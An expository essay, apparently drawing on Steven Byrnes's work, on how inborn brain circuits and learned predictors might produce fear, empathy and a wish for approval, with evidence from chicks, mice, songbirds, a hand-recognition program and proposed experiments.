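Chicks provide clearer evidence that an inborn bias can be separate from learning. A newly hatched chick will imprint on almost any conspicuous moving object. Johnson and Gabriel Horn kept chicks in the dark until testing, so they had never seen a hen. The chicks still preferred a stuffed junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken, to one that had been cut up and rearranged. The arrangement of the head and neck mattered most, and the bias was crude enough that a stuffed duck or polecat also attracted them. Horn and Brian McCabe found that damage to a part of the forebrain needed for imprinting stopped chicks from learning a particular object but left their preference for the hen.

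This bias only has to make the mother more attractive than a bush or a stone while the chick learns to recognise her. A human baby that looks at faces could learn about its parents in the same way. But looking at a face is not the same as being rewarded by it, and the face can be friendly or hostile.

### No known circuit for prestige

Together, these circuits cover company, mating, care, play and aggression, but nobody has found a circuit below the cortex that makes people want to be admired.

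The closest animal evidence concerns dominance, and even there the cortex is prominent. Researchers can raise a mouse's rank by stimulating either the prefrontal cortex or the midbrain. But *Glutamatergic projections from the substantia nigra pars reticulata to the dorsal raphe*, which reports the midbrain result, describes the prefrontal cortex as the main centre for regulating rank. *Molecular and neural control of social hierarchy by forebrain-thalamocortical circuit* notes that people's knowledge of their own rank involves the anterior cingulate, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe.

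This is weak evidence against a drive that starts below the cortex, because scanners would probably miss it. The smallest volume a scanner can pick out is a two-millimetre cube, and the human hypothalamus has room for only about 500 of these. Dulac's isolation and reunion neurons have opposite effects but sit in the same small nucleus. If people have a similar arrangement for admiration, a scan would blur the two groups together. Researchers cannot ethically test for it in healthy people with the methods they use in mice.

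Studies of mice are unlikely to reveal the circuit for prestige, because mice compete for rank by pushing and fighting. If prestige is unique to humans, as Henrich and Gil-White argued, no other animal will have the complete circuit.

A human circuit for prestige might still use older parts. If it responded to a smile, a warm voice or a hand on the shoulder, it could make a face-to-face compliment pleasant, but it would not respond to the same compliment in a letter.

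## How could a simple inborn signal attach itself to a learned idea?

A circuit below the cortex can't interpret a letter of praise, but it could come to respond to one if other neurons learned to predict its reactions. This is the core of Byrnes's answer to Sutskever. An inborn detector fires at a simple cue, such as a friendly voice. Each time it fires, a circuit in the learning subsystem strengthens its connections from the neurons that were active just beforehand. Eventually the thoughts those neurons represent can trigger the reaction without the cue.

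Genes only have to build the detector and the learning circuit, in places they can specify, and connect the two. Training then links the circuit to the neurons that represent the concept, wherever they are in a particular person's cortex, so genes don't have to specify where those neurons are. This avoids Turner's objection, because the link forms during life, after the concept does.

Byrnes describes the mechanism at length in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint subtitled "a sketch". His simplest example is the fear of spiders.

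### A crude detector and a learned predictor

In Byrnes's model, the steering subsystem issues rewards, sends the learning subsystem specific corrections, and influences what that subsystem attends to and how fast it learns. The steering subsystem needs its own senses to do this because it can't rely on learned concepts. Marblestone imagined, for example, an inborn detector for anything small, dark and high in contrast that moves quickly towards the body.

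Such a detector will mistakenly fire at centipedes and harmless spiders, and it may miss a venomous spider that sits still. It also can't respond to a spider that a person only hears about.

The learned predictor fills this gap. In *The short-term predictor* (revised in January 2026), Byrnes gives the example of a golfer who often gets hit in the face half a second after someone shouts "Fore!" The golfer soon flinches at the shout. A circuit that learns to do this needs three connections:

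- The context is a large set of signals about what the person is seeing, hearing and thinking. Most of them can be irrelevant.
- The output is the circuit's forecast, which can trigger a flinch.
- The supervisor is a signal from the steering subsystem that shows, slightly later, what the output should have been.

The circuit strengthens its connections from context signals that tend to come just before the supervisor signal, perhaps 0.3 seconds earlier. In a real brain, each connection could change depending on the activity and timing of three neurons, one for each item on the list. On Patel's podcast, Marblestone described the result as a classifier for the question "Am I about to flinch?" He expects the brain to have a similar classifier for every evolutionarily important reaction.

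Learning from a supervisor signal is faster than learning from reward alone, because the signal shows which output was wrong and in which direction. A reward or punishment shows only that something went well or badly, so the learner has to find out what to change by trial and error.

A hard-wired flinch works from birth, whereas the predictor has to learn from a few blows. But the predictor can use ideas that no ancestor had, such as "I am playing golf". One reader suggested that genes might also preset some of the predictor's connections to give it a head start. Byrnes doubts that human brains do this, but he thinks the rest of his theory would still hold if they did.

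### Three encounters with a spider

Suppose a predictor has one connection from the neurons that represent "spider". Let x be 1 when the person is thinking of a spider and 0 otherwise, and let w be the strength of the connection. The predictor's output is

y = wx

and after each experience the connection changes by

Δw = η(t − y)x

Here t is the supervisor's target and η is the learning rate. The connection starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the detector supplies a target of 1 whenever a real spider appears.

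| Encounter | Output before learning | Error (t − y) | New strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

If an output of 0.8 is enough to set off the jitters, just thinking of a spider will cause them after the third encounter. These numbers are only an illustration, and with a learning rate of 0.9, one encounter would be enough.

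Patel asked how a person could come to fear the sentence "There's a spider on your back" when the inborn detector had never responded to such a sentence. Marblestone answered that the detector receives only simple visual patterns, while the predictor receives concepts from the world model. The neurons for "spider" respond to the animal, the word and perhaps a book about spiders, so the word also activates a connection that formed when the person saw the animal.

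The predictor will also connect to anything else that reliably comes before the detector fires. Byrnes's examples are spiderwebs and a particular corner of the basement. These extra connections are useful for fear, but they mean that genes can't specify exactly which concept gets attached to the reaction. That depends on the person's experiences as well as the detector that genes build.

### How a forecast becomes a reaction

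A forecast of fear leads to fear only if the steering subsystem acts on it. In *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, Byrnes proposes that it usually does, which he calls "defer-to-predictor mode". When the steering subsystem has good evidence of its own, it switches to "override mode" and ignores the forecast.

His example is digestion. An animal that starts making digestive enzymes before it eats will digest its food sooner. If food arrives and there are too few enzymes, inborn circuits override the predictor and increase production. If the animal has been making enzymes for a long time and still hasn't eaten, the circuits override the predictor and reduce production. Otherwise, the predictor determines how much the animal makes.

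This arrangement explains why the fear of spiders doesn't fade each time someone says the word and no spider appears. If the supervisor reported only whether a spider had been there, the target would be 0 and the connection would weaken from 0.875 to about 0.44. In Byrnes's circuit, the supervisor reports which reaction the steering subsystem actually produced. In defer-to-predictor mode, that is a copy of the forecast, so

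Δw = 0.5 × (0.875 − 0.875) × 1 = 0

The forecast has made itself correct, and the connection stays as it was.

The connection does weaken when the steering subsystem overrides the forecast. Byrnes gives the example of the therapist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder, where he was terrified for about 15 minutes until the fear suddenly vanished for good. Byrnes suggests that an inborn circuit eventually cancelled the alarm because nothing was happening. That would set the target to 0, and three such corrections would reduce a connection of 0.875 to about 0.11. Byrnes admits that this explanation feels like "speculation piled on top of speculation", though he thinks it is right.

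Another predictor forecasts how good or bad things are about to be, so it does much the same job as the value function V. Byrnes imagines sitting downstairs, feeling cold and deciding to fetch a sweater. Nothing pleasant happens during the 30 seconds he spends climbing the stairs, but he keeps going because the idea of the sweater produces a good forecast and the steering subsystem accepts it. He keeps the idea in mind all the way up, so his brain can connect it to the eventual warmth in a single step, without working back through every stair.

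So far, this closely resembles the conditioned reinforcement in Heyes's account of norms. Byrnes adds many separate predictors, each for a particular reaction, such as goosebumps, crying or the release of a stress hormone. These predictors send their forecasts back to inborn circuits, which can combine them and calculate a new reward.

Laughter, which Marblestone discusses in Asterisk, is a possible example of such a combination. Byrnes thinks circuits in the hypothalamus produce laughter when there are mild signs of danger but no real threat, as when someone tickles a baby. Researchers have found circuits of this kind in tickled rats. Over the years, predictors could learn which jokes and awkward moments bring the same mixture of danger and safety. An adult could then laugh at a pun, even though the inborn rule still involves only danger and safety.

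### Why a daydream does not become frightening

Suppose someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs across the floor. The daydream came just before the detector fired, so a simple predictor would attach fear to Taylor Swift.

Byrnes's solution is involuntary attention. When the detector fires, the steering subsystem turns the eyes towards the spider and forces the cortex to think about what the eyes see, interrupting the daydream. In the formula, x for "spider" rises to 1, and x for "Taylor Swift" drops to 0 before learning happens, so the connection for "Taylor Swift" doesn't change.

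The steering subsystem can also change the learning rate. Byrnes suggests that some predictors learn only while a person is paying attention to what is in view. When the person is remembering or imagining something, these predictors still produce forecasts, but η is 0, so their connections stay fixed.

This second control may also be needed to stop the fear from fading. While a thought stays the same, its forecast is its own target, but when the thought changes, Byrnes's circuit uses the new forecast as the correct answer for the old one. If someone mentions a spider and the conversation then moves on to lunch, the forecast drops to 0, and at a learning rate of 0.5 the connection would lose half its strength. A learning rate of 0 during mere talk would prevent this loss.

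The same two controls should reduce accidental attachments, but they can't remove attachments to things that are in view whenever the spider is, such as the basement corner.

### Teaching a computer to see hands

In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, computer scientists at the Weizmann Institute, showed that a program could use a crude cue to learn a much harder concept. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* examines how babies learn to recognise hands, which are small, change shape constantly and don't stand out. The researchers gave the program about 65 minutes of video, in 30 clips, of people moving around and handling objects, without marking where the hands were.

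The program's only hint was a detector for "mover" events, in which something moves up to a stationary object and changes it. The detector divided the picture into small squares. It fired when a square had been still for two seconds, motion entered and left it within a second, and the square then stayed still for another two seconds but looked different. The detector could do this without a concept of a hand or an object.

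About 65 per cent of the regions that the detector picked out contained hands. The researchers tried several more general cues and counted the hands in the 2,500 regions that each one ranked highest:

| Cue | Regions containing a hand |
|---|---|
| Mover events | 65% |
| Any strong motion | 17% |
| Features typical of pictures of people | 1.8% |
| Visually striking areas | 0.5% |
| Areas likely to contain some object | 0.2% |

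The program then trained a hand recogniser on the mover regions. At first the recogniser found only 2 per cent of hands, mostly ones grasping something, but 97 per cent of what it labelled as hands were hands. The program followed those hands for up to two seconds as they changed shape, and learned where hands tend to be relative to the face and arms. Each method supplied new examples for the other. After three rounds, the program did almost as well as one that had learned from hands labelled by people. According to *Using Motion and Internal Supervision in Object Recognition* (2018), a thesis on the same model, the area in which the program could find hands grew from 22 to 81 per cent of the places where they appeared.

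The program also used mover events to learn to follow a person's gaze. People usually look at an object just before they touch it, so at each mover event the program stored a picture of the person's face together with the direction from the face to the object. When given a new face, it found the ten most similar stored faces and averaged their directions. Its estimate was within 20 degrees of the correct direction in 71 per cent of images of people it had not seen before. Two people shown the same small, blurry pictures scored 70 and 81 per cent.

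The model strongly supports the idea that a detector with no built-in information about hands can train a system to find them. It also shows that the choice of detector matters a great deal, since using any strong motion as the training signal worked far worse. However, the researchers supplied the program with a ready-made face detector, and they left open whether babies are born with a mover detector or acquire one early. The program also learned only to recognise things, and had no reactions for the new concepts to trigger.

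### Do children learn gaze this way?

Ten years later, some of the same researchers tested the model on children in Ethiopia who had been almost blind since early infancy because of cataracts. The children had surgery at an average age of 11. In *Gaze following requires early visual experience*, Zohary, Harari and colleagues (2022) showed them a face that turned its head or moved its eyes to one side. A balloon then appeared on one side of the screen, and the children had to touch it as fast as they could.

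The children were 60 milliseconds faster on average when the head had turned towards the balloon than when it had turned away. When only the eyes had moved, the difference was 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 52 milliseconds for children with normal sight who saw deliberately blurred pictures. Children who had their cataracts removed within a few months of birth also followed the eyes.

Before surgery, the children could see which way a head was facing, but not where the eyes were pointing. The model still detected mover events well enough to learn from heads when the researchers blurred its videos to match. After surgery, the children could see the position of the eyes, but they spent less time than other children looking at them. As a result, they often weren't attending to the eyes when they could have learned from a hand touching an object. This fits Byrnes's view that attention controls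 what the brain learns from an inborn signal. But the brain may also get worse at this kind of learning with age, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Babies of blind parents have normal sight, but their parents' eyes don't reliably point at whatever the parents are handling. In a study that Zohary and colleagues cite, these babies looked less at an adult's eyes and less at the object the adult was looking at, as we would expect if the teaching signal is poor.

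*Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* reports further support for the idea that babies come to follow gaze through simple learning. Babies' accuracy differed between horizontal and vertical directions, as an earlier experiment with a learning robot had predicted. Theories in which babies follow gaze because they understand shared attention don't predict that difference.

### Songbirds and a learned target

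A young zebra finch memorises the song of an adult tutor and then practises thousands of times until its own song matches. The bird's genes can't contain the tutor's song, so any reward for a good match must depend on something the bird has learned.

Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in finches as they sang (*Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, 2016). They sometimes played a sound that made a syllable seem distorted to the bird. Dopamine activity fell after a distorted syllable and rose when the bird had come to expect a distortion but none occurred.

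In another experiment, which the researchers describe in the Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017), they distorted one syllable half of the time and another only a fifth of the time. If a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, the bird should expect an average of 0.5 from the first and 0.8 from the second. A clean version is then better than expected by

1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the first syllable, and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for the second

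The dopamine neurons responded more strongly to a clean version of the first syllable. The birds evidently compared each syllable with their recent performance as well as with the song they were aiming for.

These signals also affect what the bird sings. Kasdin and Duffy (2025) cite experiments in which researchers activated dopamine fibres whenever a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, and the bird began to sing it higher. Disrupting dopamine made birds worse at changing their pitch. In *Songbird Ventral Pallidum Sends Diverse Performance Error Signals to Dopaminergic Midbrain*, Chen, Puzerey and colleagues (2019) found that the ventral pallidum, a region in the basal ganglia, receives input from hearing areas and sends information about song errors to dopamine neurons. Birds need this region to learn their song.

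The reward also depends on the situation. Marblestone notes that the error signals are strong when a bird practises alone but weaken when it sings to a potential mate. He suggests that the brain first learns something like a predictor for "this matches my tutor's song" and then uses it as a source of reward.

The experiments are good evidence that an inborn reward system can use a learned standard. They are weaker evidence for Byrnes's mechanism, because songbirds have brain regions devoted to song. Genes could direct the reward system to the region where the tutor's song will be stored, much as Sutskever imagined for status. A person's idea of an admired colleague has no reserved region, so the brain would have to find where that idea is stored.

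### How strong is the evidence for each part?

Byrnes is less confident about the more detailed parts of his theory. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he describes the two subsystems, the inborn detectors and the learned predictors as "rock-solid in my mind". He feels "pretty good" about the role of attention and learning rate, but regards the specific social drives he builds from these parts as much more speculative.

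The evidence for inborn detectors is good, at least in chicks and mice. It is also safe to say that the brain contains learned predictors of some kind, since animals readily learn cues for food and pain, and neuroscientists widely agree that the cerebellum learns from specific corrections.

It is less certain that the brain has a large array of separate predictors, each with its own teaching signal. In one suggestive example, fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each of which sends signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. For mammals, Byrnes cites a 2023 study by Lischinsky and colleagues, which found that two groups of amygdala neurons with different embryonic origins responded in very different circumstances and connected to different targets. He also points to dopamine neurons that fire in bursts when something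 unpleasant happens. Those bursts could correct predictors of fear. These findings fit the theory, but they would also fit others.

The weakest part is the claim that the steering subsystem copies a forecast and then uses the copy as the correct answer. Byrnes argues that this would be useful, that simple versions could have evolved early, and that it matches experience, since people salivate before they eat and feel nervous before they see the danger. But he says he has no "smoking-gun proof". When he described the circuit, he had worked through its behaviour only in his head, without simulating it. A simulation would be an easy first test and could show whether learned fears last as long as they should when thoughts keep changing.

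Byrnes has also changed his mind about where in the brain the parts of his theory are. In 2024 he rewrote much of the anatomy, saying that he had been "really confused about lots of things in 2022", and he dropped one piece of evidence after a neuroscientist explained it better. These revisions suggest that he is a careful thinker, but a theory whose parts can move to other brain regions is harder to disprove, so "rock-solid" seems too strong for his detailed account of the predictors.

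### How could researchers find the predictors?

Marblestone finds it hard to name "the exact next experiment". He thinks testing the theory properly would take very large brain-mapping projects and probably more than a few years. Byrnes suggests starting with an inborn detector, such as one for faces, then finding out which neurons it connects to and studying those one at a time.

His theory leads him to expect that the central amygdala contains dozens of small groups of neurons. Each group would have an inborn link to a particular reaction and receive a teaching signal back from the circuits that control that reaction. One group might have a fixed location and always be connected to goosebumps, but the concepts that trigger it would differ from person to person.

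Researchers could test this in mice by choosing one of these groups of neurons, then training some mice to expect a puff of air after a sound and others to expect it after a smell. If Byrnes is right, the same group of neurons should come to respond to the sound in the first mice and to the smell in the second. Blocking the returning signal during training should prevent this, although the mice would still flinch at the puff. Producing the signal artificially after a harmless cue should make the mice react to that cue. Silencing the neurons after training should remove the learned reaction but leave the inborn one.

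If mice learned normally without the returning signal, that group of neurons could not be a predictor of the kind Byrnes describes. One such result might only mean that the researchers had chosen the wrong neurons. Repeated results like this across many reactions, along with detailed maps showing no returning signals, would be strong evidence against the theory.

Even a clear success would show only that the mechanism works for simple cues. To show that it works for ideas, researchers would need an animal that can recognise the same thing in several forms. They could train a monkey to link a symbol with an object, follow the object alone with a puff of air, and then show the symbol. The predictor should respond to the symbol the first time, even though a puff had never followed it.

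## Could that mechanism produce a wish for status?

A learned predictor can spread an inborn fear from a moving spider to the word "spider". A wish for admiration would also need an inborn reaction to start from, but admiration has no distinctive look or sound to trigger one. A smile, for example, can be warm, polite or mocking. Byrnes therefore has to explain how the steering subsystem, which has no learned concepts, could respond to what somebody else feels.

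In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes a "compassion / spite circuit" that combines four signals. The first indicates that another person is present or in mind. The second is a brief estimate of how that person feels, made by predictors that learned from one's own feelings. The third, a friend-or-enemy setting, determines whether the other person's pleasure feels good or bad, and the fourth, arousal, determines how strongly. Byrnes designed the circuit to explain why people care about others' happiness and suffering, but he argues that it would also make them want to be admired, without any extra parts.

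### A signal that someone is there

Byrnes thinks the steering subsystem has crude inborn detectors for faces, voices, touch and the way people walk. Any of them can switch on a shared signal, which he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of one's own species). A learned predictor can also switch it on, so the signal can be active when you think about a friend in another country.

Byrnes is confident about this part because nearly all animals treat their own species differently from everything else, for example when they mate, fight or raise young. This is good evidence for the detectors but weaker evidence for a single shared signal, because an animal could use separate signals for mating and fighting. If the signal exists, he would look for it first in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, where Dulac's laboratory found neurons that respond to company.

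*The Superior Colliculus and Amygdala Support Evaluation of Face Trait in Blindsight* provides some evidence that people can detect faces without the usual visual route. The patients were blind in half of the visual field because of damage to the primary visual cortex. Researchers tested how well they could tell apart faces in the blind half that differed in how trustworthy or dominant they looked. The researchers concluded that this ability depended on the amygdala and its functional connection with the superior colliculus. But the patients could still see faces in the other half of the visual field, so they may have learned these responses.

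### Using one's own feelings to estimate someone else's

Byrnes explains the next signal with an imaginary boss, Zoe, who enjoys pushing people around. If you worked for her, your brain would have to keep track of both how meeting her makes you feel and how she seems to feel.

He proposes a separate predictor for each. Both predict arousal, the state of alertness in which the heart speeds up and the pupils widen. The first learns from what you see, and soon predicts stress whenever Zoe approaches. The second learns only while you are paying attention to your own body, using your concepts of bodily feelings. By learning that the feeling of stress goes with actual stress, it turns a learned concept into a signal that inborn circuits can use.

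When you notice Zoe, the person signal draws your attention away from your own body for a fraction of a second. Your concepts of feelings can then settle on whatever best fits your other thoughts, which are about Zoe. If she looks tense, "stress" becomes active, and the second predictor responds as it would to your own stress. Because the person signal is on, the steering subsystem treats the forecast as information about someone else. The same mechanism would work for pleasure, anger or pain.

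This is much less than everyday empathy, since you don't have to imagine Zoe's life or share her mood. The method also works only for feelings. If you imagine Zoe looking at a saxophone, no inborn circuit can use that information, because genes could not have prepared one for saxophones. Byrnes therefore expects social instincts to respond directly to what others seem to feel, and to their thoughts only through those feelings.

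### Would empathy arise anyway?

Sutskever suggested a simpler explanation to Patel earlier in their interview. He said empathy emerges from modelling others "with the same circuit that we use to model ourselves", which he thought was the most efficient way to model them. If so, genes might not need to build special machinery for caring about others.

Beren Millidge (2023) makes the case in more detail in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*. A brain that stored "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" as unrelated ideas would need two copies of every such concept, and about twice as much experience to learn them. Sharing neurons between the two ideas is more efficient. When the brain learns that its own pain is bad, some of that value should then spread to other people's pain. Millidge expects the effect to be stronger for those who resemble us, and cites evidence that people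 feel more empathy for their own group and for species closely related to ours. He also cites experiments in which rats refused to press a lever for food if doing so shocked another rat.

In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes accepts that the ideas overlap but argues that the overlap isn't enough to make anyone care. Tofu and feta look similar, but someone who likes one won't keep liking the other after finding that it tastes bad. When you eat tofu, you taste it and feel full, but when your friend Ahmed eats tofu, you stay hungry. A brain that learns from reward will soon tell these situations apart.

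The learning rule for spiders shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a baby enjoys hugs, and the sight of someone else getting a hug at first produces a forecast of 0.8. No hug follows, so the target is 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the forecast falls to

0.8 → 0.4 → 0.2 → 0.1

after three occasions. With a learning rate of 0 it stays at 0.8. Byrnes's circuit therefore needs to switch learning off whenever the predictor is responding to another person's feelings. Without that, experience would gradually remove the response.

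A reader suggested that the value might last without special machinery, because other people's happiness tends to predict our own. Parents in a good mood look after their children better, and being nice to people benefits us almost everywhere. Byrnes replied that people readily drop childhood habits that no longer benefit them, and that teenagers are notorious for neglecting their parents' feelings while they still depend on them.

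His argument is convincing against the idea that shared concepts alone would produce lasting concern for others, but less so against the reader's version, in which experience keeps rewarding kindness. The rats that refused food aren't conclusive evidence, because they could have an inborn dislike of another rat's distress calls.

### Friend, enemy and the size of the reaction

Whether somebody else's pleasure is welcome depends on who they are. Byrnes proposes that the steering subsystem has a setting that ranges from friend to enemy and reverses the effect:

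| | They seem pleased | They seem displeased |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Feels good | Feels bad, which motivates compassion |
| **Enemy** | Feels bad, which motivates spite | Feels good (schadenfreude) |

He suspects that two groups of neurons, one for friends and one for enemies, inhibit each other, much as the neurons for hunger and fullness do in the hypothalamus. If so, you could switch quickly between admiring a rival's skill and enjoying her failure, but you couldn't do both at once.

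Byrnes only partly explains what determines the setting, which is an important part of the theory. The setting probably moves towards "friend" for people who bring you good things, such as food when you are hungry, and several other inborn circuits may contribute.

Arousal determines how strong the reaction is. Byrnes means the brief jump in arousal when you notice someone, not how alert you are in general. He likes both his neighbour and his boss, but a conversation with his boss feels more important, so he reacts more strongly to his boss's mood. The locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons in the brainstem, can raise and lower arousal within half a second.

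Byrnes presents the circuit as a diagram, but its logic is roughly

r = c × a × f × p

Here r is the reward, c is 1 if the person signal is on and 0 if it is off, a is arousal, f runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, and p is how pleased the other person seems, with negative values for displeasure. Suppose your neighbour and your boss both seem moderately pleased, so p is 0.5. If your arousal is 0.2 for your neighbour and 0.8 for your boss, the rewards are

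1 × 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.1 for your neighbour, and 1 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.4 for your boss

If your boss became an enemy, the reward would change to −0.4. Byrnes thinks the formula fails at high arousal, because very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

### How being looked at turns sympathy into a wish for admiration

The circuit described so far rewards you when your friends are happy for any reason. A wish for admiration is narrower, because you want them to be happy with you. The steering subsystem might seem to need another signal to show what their happiness is about.

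Byrnes thinks the timing of the reward makes this unnecessary. If you overhear Zoe's voice in the next room, she may not know you are there, but if she turns and makes eye contact, she is almost certainly thinking about you. Looking at you is also one of the most arousing things another person can do. So the circuit reacts most strongly when the other person has you in mind. The same is true when someone wearing sunglasses turns to face you, or when someone walks up and says "hey".

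In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes describes how such moments create a desire. The brain attaches value to whatever concept was active just before a reward, and the concept keeps that value only if it continues to predict rewards. Suppose most of your rewards from Zoe come when she looks at you and seems pleased. The concept "Zoe is pleased with me" will then predict reward better than "Zoe is pleased", and you will start to want her to be pleased with you for its own sake.

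Depending on whom the other person is thinking about, Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward:

| | They are thinking about you | They are not thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | **Approval Reward**: you want them to like and admire you | **Sympathy Reward**: you want them to be happy |
| **Enemy** | **Provocation Reward**: you want to pick a fight with them | **Schadenfreude Reward**: you want them to suffer |

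These are four uses of one circuit. Genes would not have to specify a drive for admiration separately, because it would develop from the way people normally meet.

Since arousal affects the size of the reward, some people's admiration should matter far more than others'. Byrnes first thought we want people's admiration in proportion to how much we admire them. He now thinks the strength of that desire depends on how important the encounter feels, which would explain why people care about the approval of a boss they only mildly like. He says his nine-year-old son constantly tried to impress his parents but hardly cared about the opinion of a four-year-old who idolised him.

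There is reasonable evidence that being looked at has a special effect on the brain. According to *Eye Gaze in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, eye contact activates the amygdala and other structures below the cortex, which then activate wide areas of the cortex. *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Conscious and Unconscious Gaze-Triggered Attentional Orienting* cites a patient with cortical blindness whose amygdala response varied with the direction of eyes the patient couldn't see. However, Byrnes counts the amygdala among the parts of the brain that learn, so these responses may not be inborn.

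The proposal doesn't depend on sight. A blind child can tell from a voice, a touch or the sound of her own name that she has someone's attention. If Byrnes is right, people born blind should also come to want admiration, as Patel expected.

### From a parent's smile to votes on a forum

The example of an imaginary girl called Maya shows how the parts could work together over a lifetime. As a baby, Maya feels pleasure when she is fed and held. One of her predictors learns to connect her still very simple concept of pleasure with the inborn signals that accompany the feeling.

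When Maya's father bends over the cot and smiles, his face and voice switch on the person signal, and his gaze raises her arousal. She has learned to associate smiles with pleasure, partly because she and her father have often been happy at the same time. Her predictor therefore responds to his smile, and since he counts as a friend, she gets a reward.

At two, Maya builds a tower and looks round to see whether her father is watching. She has learned that some things she does make him look at her and smile. The idea "Dad is pleased with me" has become attractive, so she builds more towers and makes sure he sees them.

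A few years later, she no longer needs him to be there. Walking home from school with a good mark, she imagines telling him about it. The thought switches on the person signal and a forecast of his pleasure, so she gets a small reward straight away. Byrnes thinks adults do this perhaps thousands of times a day, and that pride consists largely of such moments. After someone important compliments one of his blog posts, he feels an urge to reread it. He suspects he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph as he rereads.

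At sixteen, Maya posts an answer on an internet forum and gets 40 votes. She can't see any faces, but she knows that a vote means somebody read her answer and liked it. That thought shares many concepts with her earlier experiences of approval, so her learned predictors respond to it, and the steering subsystem produces a reward.

On Heyes's account of learning, Maya would enjoy the votes because of their learned value V, which should fade if votes never led to anything else. On Byrnes's account, the pleasure could last because the idea of approval sets off the inborn circuit again and produces a new reward r. But this explanation relies on self-confirming forecasts, the least certain part of his theory of learned predictors.

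Byrnes also has to explain why evolution would build in this reward when any sensible person can see that being liked is useful. He compares the reward to pain. People who can't feel pain often injure themselves carelessly, even though they know they will suffer for it later. Children are especially bad at acting on distant benefits, so genes that make approval feel good now could be more effective than a child's own reasoning that she will one day need allies.

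### Why compassion and ambition don't always go together

If one circuit produces both compassion and a wish for admiration, we might expect the most compassionate people to care most about status too. In Byrnes's experience, though, some people care much more about one than the other. He attributes this difference to when the circuit is active in each person's life.

His example is Phoebe, who barely reacts when she glimpses someone or hears a distant voice but reacts strongly when someone looks at her or speaks to her. Suppose that in one day 10 people address her, with an arousal of 0.9 each time, and she notices 50 others, with an arousal of 0.02. If all of them are friends and equally pleased, the rewards add up to

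10 × 0.9 = 9 when people are thinking about her, and 50 × 0.02 = 1 when they are not

Nine-tenths of her reward comes from people who have her in mind, so she should mostly learn to want approval.

Suppose someone else finds eye contact overwhelming and avoids it. Only two people address him, and he reacts to each with an arousal of 0.9. He reacts to each of the 50 others with an arousal of 0.2. The totals are 1.8 and 10, so only about 15 per cent of his reward comes from people who are thinking about him. He should become more compassionate than ambitious. Byrnes suggests that this is why many autistic people, in his view, have fairly typical compassion but an unusually weak wish for admiration.

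The brain evidence on autism is mixed. The review of eye gaze discusses the hypothesis that autistic people avoid others' eyes, a hypothesis that fits Byrnes's account. But the article on gaze-triggered attention cites studies in which autistic people's amygdalas responded less than usual to averted eyes and emotional expressions. Those studies did not test direct eye contact, so they don't contradict Byrnes, but they also don't support the idea of a generally overactive response to other people.

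Byrnes's explanation also predicts that people whose arousal is generally low, such as extraverts and thrill-seekers, tend to want status more strongly relative to their compassion. He says he hasn't checked this prediction, and he doesn't hold it firmly because many other things affect both drives. That caution is reasonable, but it means that a negative result would be only weak evidence against the theory.

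### A separate drive to be feared

The circuit explains prestige better than dominance, because a bully's victims are not pleased with him. Byrnes proposes a second circuit for the drive to be feared. It would estimate whether the other person feels fear or wants to submit, and reward you in proportion to your own arousal. Like the first circuit, it would be most active when the other person is looking at you, so you would come to want people to be afraid of you in particular.

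This second circuit, as Byrnes drew it, has a flaw. If a bully threatened you and a friend, your friend's submission could give you a reward. He suggests the circuit may switch off when you are frightened yourself.

Byrnes worked out the drive to be feared in much less detail than the wish for admiration, and he expects that people have many other social instincts.

### Objections to the circuit

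The neurons in the diagram are hypothetical. Nobody has identified the friend-or-enemy setting or the signal that indicates another person's pleasure, and Byrnes can only guess where to look.

Experiments on behaviour may not help much. One reader proposed testing whether stage fright increases when performers look at the audience's eyes. Byrnes replied that he could explain more fear among people who looked more, because eye contact might cause fear, and also less fear, because frightened people might avoid the audience's eyes. Measuring arousal at the moment of eye contact would be more informative, but he said that even then an unexpected result probably wouldn't change his mind on anything important. A theory compatible with so many possible results gains little support from explaining everyday life. Tracing the neurons in animals would be a much better test.

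Another reader doubted that Approval Reward could explain why people punish norm-breakers. Punishing a liar wins approval only if others already understand that people punish what they disapprove of. Approval could therefore keep the practice going but couldn't start it.

Byrnes's answer had two steps. First, suppose Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will order only one. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to treat her as an enemy and gets angry. Everyone learns from such quarrels that people get angry about things they dislike. Second, suppose Carol wants to impress Doris, who values honesty. If Carol gets angry at a liar, Doris will conclude that Carol values honesty too. The reader found this plausible but wanted to know how the friend-or-enemy setting changes, which Byrnes had not worked out in detail.

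Alternatively, people may simply have an inborn drive for prestige. Byrnes imagines bringing Zoe good news. Someone with a prestige drive would do it because Zoe will think more highly of them afterwards. In his theory, Zoe's pleasure on hearing the news is itself rewarding, and greater prestige is a side effect. He admits that the two theories predict much the same behaviour.

The two explanations may predict different effects from brain damage or genetic conditions. If one circuit serves both compassion and the wish for admiration, damage to it should weaken both, whereas a separate prestige drive could be lost while compassion remained. Supporters of a separate drive would also have to explain how inborn neurons recognise prestige, which is the problem that Byrnes's circuit is meant to solve.

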